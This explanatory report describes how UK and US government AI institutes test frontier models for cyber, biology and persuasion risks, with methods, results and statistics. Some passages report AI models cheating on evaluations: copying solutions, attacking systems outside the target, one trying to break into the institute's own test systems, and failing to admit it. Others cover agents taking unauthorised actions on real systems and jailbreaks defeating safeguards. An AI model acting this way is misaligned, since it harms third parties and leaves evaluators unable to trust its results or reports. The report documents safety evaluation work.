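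UK AISI also wants the developer to guarantee that it does not log the tests, because a record of the prompts would reveal the institute's questions. The developer could then train a later model on them, even by accident, and that model's score would be a poor measure of its ability. Some questions may also draw on secret knowledge about weapons or attackers.

A research project at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to set out the risks on both sides more systematically. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers see only the model's outputs and basic documentation. Grey-box access adds things like fine-tuning, the model's raw written reasoning and internal evaluation results, so it covers most of what UK AISI requested.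 White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), internal activity and training data.

The RUSI matrix shows how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk, such as theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. The rating is high if the access is the main means of attack, medium if it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Write access, which lets someone change the model, is the most dangerous by these ratings. Asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results are the least dangerous overall, but both carry some risk. For example, an attacker who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. Stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after a test has ended, add to the danger at every level.

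The tests that best imitate a well-resourced attacker require fine-tuning, which is a form of write access and therefore one of the kinds of access that developers have most reason to refuse. Hurel and colleagues suggest confining fine-tuning to a sandbox and making credentials expire automatically, which should reduce the risk without ruling out the test. To prevent theft, they also recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the logs, which is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's request that the developer promise to keep no logs. One possible compromise is for the institute to hold the logs itself and release them only if it suspects a breach.

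The matrix's ratings are only indicative and are meant as a starting point for negotiation. Google funded the project, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The matrix covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. A state institute has similar access but may have stronger security and different legal duties, so the ratings apply to it only by analogy.

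### From elicitation to publication

Once they have access, staff begin with a development set, which consists of practice tasks that do not count towards the final score. They read what the model did and fix any faults they find in the prompts or software. They use separate tasks for this stage because tuning the prompts on the scored tasks would lead them to overestimate the model.

The testers then run the full set of tasks. In many of them, the model acts as an agent. The testing software sends it a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes a command, the software runs it in a sandbox, and the result goes into the next prompt. This continues until the model finishes or reaches its step limit. In a typical cyber task, the model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a target computer, and a program can check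 whether the answer is correct.

Open-ended questions take more work to score. Experts write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and another model marks the answers against it. Staff then compare a sample of its marks with marks from human experts. The institutes also compare the scores with a baseline, such as the performance of human specialists or earlier models.

Automated scores leave out much of what happens when a person and a model work together. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) described a partial remedy in their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model failed certain cyber tasks, a UK AISI tester gave it a hint, or corrected one of its steps and let it continue. This measured how much help the model needed, which could matter a great deal if a real attacker could provide that help. Staff also checked the automated results by hand. In some cases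 the model had obtained the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and staff counted these as successes.

After the quality checks, the institute reports to the developer, ideally before launch. It has to explain a weakness clearly enough for the company to fix it without revealing the whole test. Findings that touch on national security are even harder to share, and in 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to do it. UK AISI publishes only some of its results and leaves out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. If its publications don't mention a subject, the institute may not have tested it, or may have tested it and withheld the findings.

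### The three tiers

A full investigation of every model would take too long, so in 2024 UK AISI was piloting a tiered approach, using quick tests to decide whether a model needed longer ones. The later tiers use more red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail as an adversary would.

| Tier | Work | Time | When the institute uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days of testing, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | At the start, to find possible concerns quickly |
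| 2: standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | A further one to two weeks | Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in ability over the best earlier models |
| 3: elevated | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes experiments with people | Several weeks | Ability has jumped significantly, or Tier 2 produced worrying findings |

Putting a model through all three in turn could take testers more than a month. To gain time, UK AISI considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one the developer would release. It had not decided how similar the two would have to be.

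The greatest weakness is in the first tier, whose quick tests UK AISI expected to have low accuracy and to miss some of a model's ability. A false alarm adds a week or two of work, but after a false negative, nobody runs the tests that could correct it. It therefore makes sense to set a low trigger for Tier 2. The institute called the tiers a work in progress, and no post on its blog up to late October 2026 announces a revised version.

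### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024, after CAISI and UK AISI had tested it together. Each institute ran its own tests in cyber-security and in software and AI development. Both also looked at biology, but only CAISI's biology results are public.

The institutes tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. It also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. According to the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They ran the full tests, found that problems remained, went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. Without these repairs, a formatting fault could have looked like a lack of skill. Even so, a later version that used tools more reliably might have scored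 higher, which is a drawback of testing an early version as a proxy for the released one.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public cyber challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: cyber tasks for an apprentice | 36% | 46% |
| CAISI: improving machine-learning models | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
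| UK AISI: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The cyber figures are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. An "apprentice" here is someone with one to three years of professional experience. In the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the greatest improvement humans had achieved.

CAISI tested o1 on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without software tools, o1 did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables. Tools for analysing biological data raised its scores, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

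US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concluded that o1 was roughly level overall with models that were already public, except in cryptography, where it did better. On CAISI's challenges, o1 solved everything that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had solved. Its ten-point lead is weaker evidence by itself, because each score had a standard error of about eight points. None of the models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cyber-security agency CISA also read records of the attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

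The two joint reports also show how rough the numbers were. In November, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of UK AISI's 14 apprentice tasks. In December, the institute reported a score of 46% on 13 tasks for the same model. That change is as large as the gap between o1 and Sonnet in the December test. With so few tasks, one more success raises the score by more than seven points, so the results could support a broad judgement that the models were similar, but not a ranking.

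The institutes disclosed other limitations. CAISI stopped each cyber attempt after 100 messages, and both institutes spent much less on the tests than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost. UK AISI tried only one agent design in its cyber tests and had few tasks above apprentice level. It said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities, and neither institute offered the results as evidence that the model was safe to release.

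OpenAI received the findings before launch, but the institutes did not publish them until 18 December, 13 days after the release. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentioned the government tests and said that the results were "not included in this report". The institutes' summary does not mention any change that OpenAI made in response.

The delay had been longer for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledged the joint test, but the institutes did not publish their findings until 19 November, when customers had already been using the model for four weeks. Unlike the o1 test, this one covered the model's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most of US AISI's attempts and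 that UK AISI could also routinely get past them.

### How practice has changed

Testers still follow much the same steps as in 2024, but they now let models do much more work on each task. A fixed limit of 100 messages can stop a capable agent halfway through a long task. In 2026 UK AISI found that the token budget, which is how much text a model may read and write on one task, had a marked effect on results. Models succeeded more often with larger budgets, and the choice of budget also changed how fast the frontier appeared to be advancing. The institute's 2025 structured protocol for elicitation experiments should make it easier to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more effort by the testers.

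Testers also have more reason to read the records of what an agent did. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers can no longer assume from a correct flag that the model used the skill the task was meant to measure. Nobody can read every step of hundreds of long attempts, so the institute has built software that searches the records for passages a person should check.

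Access to models without some of their safeguards has become more routine, at least in cyber-security. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, as a trusted partner, the institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. The institute had given agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, so that they could download the tools a human attacker would have. After agents took unauthorised actions on real systems in July 2026, it decided that staff must justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

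## Automated capability tests and simulated cyber-attacks

In an automated capability test, software gives a model a task, records what the model does and scores the result. Staff can run the same test on every new model, so they can track progress over several years as well as judge a single release. The institutes use these tests to measure what models know about biology and chemistry, and whether they can complete small hacking tasks or attack whole simulated networks. UK AISI has published most about cyber-attacks, where a program can usually check whether the model succeeded.

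### Question sets

The quickest test design is a list of questions. UK AISI used several such lists in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (18 December 2025) describes the report as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are changing.

Two of the lists, one in biology and one in chemistry, each contain more than 280 questions on tasks such as designing an experiment or reading the output of a scientific program. The model writes its own answers instead of picking from given options, and another language model marks them. UK AISI compares the results with those of people who hold doctorates or have similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models overtook these experts in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 1.6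 times as high, or about 61%.

Models did even better on questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions of this kind, while the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts for the first time on questions with photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish.

In a longer kind of task, the model writes a complete laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two grading models score it from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. UK AISI also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that high-scoring ones were workable. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. They were weaker at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled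 to complete a design, for example by joining the pieces in the wrong order.

The marking model can make mistakes, such as accepting a confident answer that a specialist would reject. UK AISI was still working on ways to check its automatic markers when it published the report. Even perfect marking would measure only what a model can write. The institutes need experiments with people, covered in the next section, to find out whether a beginner could use the advice in a laboratory.

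### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

UK AISI's smaller cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a hidden flag. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 of them at four levels of difficulty. The lowest level suits someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the next suits an apprentice. Practitioner tasks require three to ten years of professional experience, and expert tasks require at least ten. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

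Real attacks require many such skills in sequence. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can safely watch a model attempt the whole sequence. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A second range, Cooling Tower, concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In both, the testers give the model access to the network at the start, so it does not have to break in.

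A model can be good at every step of a range and still rarely complete it. If it had a 95% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and could not retry any, it would finish only 19% of the time. In practice, models can go back and try something else, but one step they cannot solve may still block everything after it. UK AISI therefore reports both the number of attempts that reached the end of a range and the average number of steps completed.

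Capture-the-flag results also come in two forms, the average success rate over all attempts and pass@k. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains pass@k as the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 10% success rate per attempt becomes 65% over ten attempts.

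Pass@k is the more relevant measure for an attacker who can keep trying without consequences, while the average matters more if the first failure would alert the victim. The difference also affects comparisons over time, because UK AISI's December 2024 scores for o1 were pass@10 and its 2026 scores are averages. A model therefore has to be better to get the same percentage in 2026.

### Cyber results up to autumn 2026

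The Trends Report found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task. Models were still largely unable to carry out attacks with several stages. The report gives results for the first three of nine flags on an early range, with each flag attempted separately. Models increasingly found the easiest flag but seldom found the other two.

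Within four months a model had completed a much longer attack. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an average success rate of 73% on expert tasks. The model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

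OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached almost the same level about three weeks later. Digital Watch reported that it averaged 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, for example five at each of 21 tasks. If UK AISI calculated them that way, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score was also a few points lower than in the April report, so the order of the top two models means little.

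GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities.

In May, UK AISI published results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the first on both ranges.

| Model | When published | The Last Ones: completed attempts | Cooling Tower: completed attempts |
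|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in a May report) | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | None reported |

Ten attempts are too few to reliably detect small differences in ability. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would have appeared by chance about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

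Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the newest model in the table. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly in July 2026, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes its one success on The Last Ones. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that, in another part of the test, the model produced no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading American models managed 20. A model can therefore get through a network with many known kinds of weakness and still be poor at writing difficult exploits. The section on tests made without the developer's help covers how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

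The institutes have published little comparable work on the closed models released since then. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release, but as of late October its blog listed no separate report on the cyber abilities of any closed model after GPT-5.5. The available figures come from OpenAI and Irregular, a security firm that worked with it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI judged that the model met the company's "Critical" cyber threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. These tests use different tasks from UK AISI's, so they do not show how Astra would score on the institute's scale, but they suggest that progress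 continued after the spring.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

A success rate depends on which tasks the testers chose, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them. UK AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, not how long the model takes. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software tasks.

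To apply it, UK AISI first gives each capture-the-flag task a human time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that staff timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (h / H)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time h, H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its success falls on longer tasks. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is H divided by 4^(1/b), which is always shorter than H. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

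If task length grows exponentially from h1 to h2 over a time t, and d is the time it takes to double, then h2 = h1 × 2^(t/d). Rearranging this gives the doubling time:

d = t × ln 2 / ln(h2/h1)

The Trends Report says that the task length at which models succeed half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025. A rise from 10 to 60 minutes over 30 months gives a doubling time of 30 × 0.693 / 1.792, or 11.6 months. UK AISI estimated roughly eight months. The two figures are compatible because the report gives only an upper limit for the first length and a lower limit for the second. A rise from 5 to 70 minutes would also fit, and it gives a doubling time of 7.9 months. UK AISI's estimate also uses all the leading models in the period instead of only the first and last.

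By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, this time for the 80% horizon. At that rate, task length grows about 5.9-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold when it doubles every eight months. The newer estimate may be lower partly because it starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, and leaves out the slower years before. It does not depend heavily on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each in turn. METR's data on software tasks give a similar estimate of 4.2 months.

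Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but UK AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. To get usable estimates, the institute had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which it describes as relatively low. The human times for the longest tasks are also the least certain, because few experts have completed them.

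Progress is also uneven across tasks, which an average horizon doesn't show. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore fail at some tasks that an expert can finish in two hours and succeed at some that take longer.

### Why a low score can mislead

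A capable model can fail by chance, as well as because of weak prompts or poor tools. If a model has a 10% success rate on a task, the probability that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With five attempts, the number UK AISI used for its expert tasks, the probability is 59%. Testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

This is less of a problem for an overall score averaged over dozens of tasks, but it matters a great deal when testing whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row one time in twenty. The attempts also may not be independent. If the model makes the same wrong assumption every time, further attempts tell testers little, although a small change in the instructions might let it succeed.

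An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. In one experiment from the Trends Report, UK AISI staff spent two weeks improving an agent's tools and instructions without changing the model. The agent's success rate on practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best version solved a quarter of the tasks with about 13% of the tokens an unimproved agent needed.

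In 2026 UK AISI and its partners studied how giving models more tokens affects their performance. Earlier models had usually gained little, since they lost track of what they had done or repeated their mistakes. UK AISI and Irregular each tested larger budgets on part of their private cyber tasks, using models released up to November 2025. The agents summarised their earlier work as they went, so they could continue after their working memory was full. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, the post describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could change whether it crosses a capability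 threshold.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens brought roughly the same gain as going from 5 million to 10 million, at five times the additional cost. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a government can easily afford. Longer tasks, more repeats and more models would increase the total. Irregular proposed tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

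*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks to check whether this holds outside cyber-security. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On the medical test HealthBench, a much larger budget added only 0.3 points. UK AISI thinks that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it crashes.

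Most of the cyber results had not levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of tokens before the limit, success was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Mythos Preview at a high one.

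These gains depend partly on the feedback the model receives and how leniently its answers are scored. In the cyber tasks, the model was told when it had succeeded, and one correct submission counted as a success however many wrong ones came before. McFadyen and colleagues compared this setup with one without feedback, though only outside cyber-security. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The difference probably matters less for hacking, because an attacker can often see whether an exploit has worked. It matters more for a user who asks a scientific question and cannot tell which of several answers is right.

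Larger token budgets also increase the estimates of task length. For the most capable models, the 80% horizon on UK AISI's cyber tasks rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Changing only the budget therefore increases the horizon sevenfold, or by 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months of model improvement at one doubling every 4.7 months.

The larger budget also makes the trend over the past year's models about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. This is because longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have improved most on those. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the minimum number of tokens rose almost in proportion to the time a human would take. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens and one-hour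 tasks took millions. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

UK AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and reports how success changes with budget. Two models can be compared fairly only at the same budget. The choice of budget also depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. A well-funded intelligence service might spend far more than 100 million tokens on an important target, while low-budget results better indicate what a criminal with little money could do. As prices fall, such criminals will be able to afford budgets that only well-funded attackers can afford now.

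### When a model cheats

Success can also mislead, because a model may cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model the institute checked tried to cheat some of the time. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that breaks the rules or lies outside the scope of the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for a published solution, attacking a computer that was not the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

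To find these attempts, UK AISI had another language model read the records of each run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The rate was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more or less often. The true rates could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The rates count all detected attempts, many of which did not produce a flag.

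In one case, staff had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but the institute acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Undetected cheating raises a model's score, but counting cheated attempts as failures can make the score too low, since the model might also have been able to solve the task properly. Suppose a model finds the flag in 60 of 100 attempts, ten of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if the testers count all 60 as successes, 50% if they count the ten as failures, and 56% (50 out of 90) if they leave the ten out. A model can also use up its tokens on a shortcut that fails before it tries the intended method.

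The kind of shortcut also matters. Copying a published solution doesn't show that a model can attack a system nobody has written about. If a model instead breaks into the test software, it has shown real hacking skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure, and testers who record that run as a plain failure would miss a warning sign.

UK AISI says that staff read the records behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a success obtained by cheating. That is good reason to trust the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scores, though staff could have overlooked a shortcut that resembled ordinary work. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Reading the records takes time that testers may not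 have before a release, and cheating can make a result unusable. UK AISI says it badly affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From a simulated network to a real attack

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network in several ways. The model starts with access that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the designers have made sure that a route to the end exists. Nobody is defending the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks by itself once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

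Many organisations have weak defences, so even the narrow conclusion is serious. The tests may also underestimate some attackers. UK AISI's standard range tests give each model a fresh network and no human help, whereas a skilled attacker could step in when a model gets stuck, or use several models together. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using the progress that a different model had made against a target, which saved time and money.

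RAND also found that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation, meaning that models solve so many of them that the test no longer distinguishes between models. It recommended environments with active defenders. UK AISI had reached a similar view in April 2026 and planned ranges with monitoring, intruder-detection software on individual computers, and responses to attacks in progress. A model that works quickly but is easy to detect could do much worse on these ranges than on The Last Ones, which would change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

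Better ranges would still not measure harm. Damage depends on how many people want to carry out attacks, which victims they choose, whether they can get the model, and how fast defenders repair their systems, perhaps with help from the same models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a dispute about inferring danger from test scores. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software, and sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber tests. UK AISI's results support the sceptics' comparison, but they don't settle whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Two models with similar scores could both be dangerous, and neither had faced a defended network in the institute's published tests.

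## Experiments with people

Most of the dangers the institutes test for involve a person as well as a model, such as a beginner following a model's laboratory advice or a voter being persuaded by a model. To study how models affect people, researchers use controlled trials, as in medicine. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task and measure the difference in results, called the uplift. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the model.

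An automated test can only approximate how much a model helps a beginner, because experts write its questions. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then act on it, and may fail at any of these. The comparison group also matters, because even a model that gives good answers adds little if people can find the same advice with a search engine.

Researchers express uplift in several ways, and the choice can make the same result look larger or smaller. Suppose 20% of people succeed without a model and 54% succeed with one. The difference is 34 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 0.54 / 0.20 = 2.7. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 0.25 without the model and 1.17 with it, so the odds ratio is 4.7.

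### Political persuasion

UK AISI's most detailed published experiments with people concern political persuasion, where the volunteers are the model's audience rather than its users. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The team came from UK AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and *Science* published the results in December 2025.

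Volunteers rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The model had instructions to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The difference between the two groups' average final ratings, which is the measure of the effect, averaged 9.4 points across the conditions.

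The researchers mainly wanted to know what makes a model persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, despite widespread fears about such targeting. Further training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose a small open-weight model's replies raised that model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. An institute that tested only the largest models for persuasion would therefore miss some of the most persuasive systems.

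Telling the models to supply facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under a different instruction. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that accuracy may fall because a model making so many claims runs out of reliable facts. The false claims probably didn't add to the persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

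These experiments compared models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four more experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared models with skilled people. Five of the eight authors have posts at UK AISI, which also supported the work. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a model or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

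The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The "selected" members of the public came from the top 10% of 1,154 entrants in an online persuasion tournament.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | The models' lead (points) |
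|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. Forty-three of them returned to practise against the model and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations. They then trailed the models in the same experiment by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first experiment. (The table's figure of 4.6 is lower because it pools the models' results from three experiments.)

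When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models no longer outperformed the coached debaters. Without those limits, the models had produced replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which suggests that their advantage comes largely from the amount of information they can supply. The chat software may have exaggerated that advantage, since the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

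The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions did not last. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to matter much months later, but one held just before a vote could. In the 2025 study, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after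 a month. Both studies paid people to take part, and it is unclear how many would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot without payment.

### Biology

In biology experiments, volunteers act as the model's users. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, using either frontier models or the internet alone. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the model group would have. Even the low end of the interval is a substantial effect, but the result covers only written protocols.

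UK AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence of uplift because the institute gave no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked a model. The most motivated participants may also have used the model more and worked more carefully.

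The largest public trial of laboratory work came from outside government. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, mostly worked at the research non-profit Active Site, and one senior author came from METR. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry body of AI developers, and from Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI was among the authors' employers or the funders, though people from government sat on the advisory board, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

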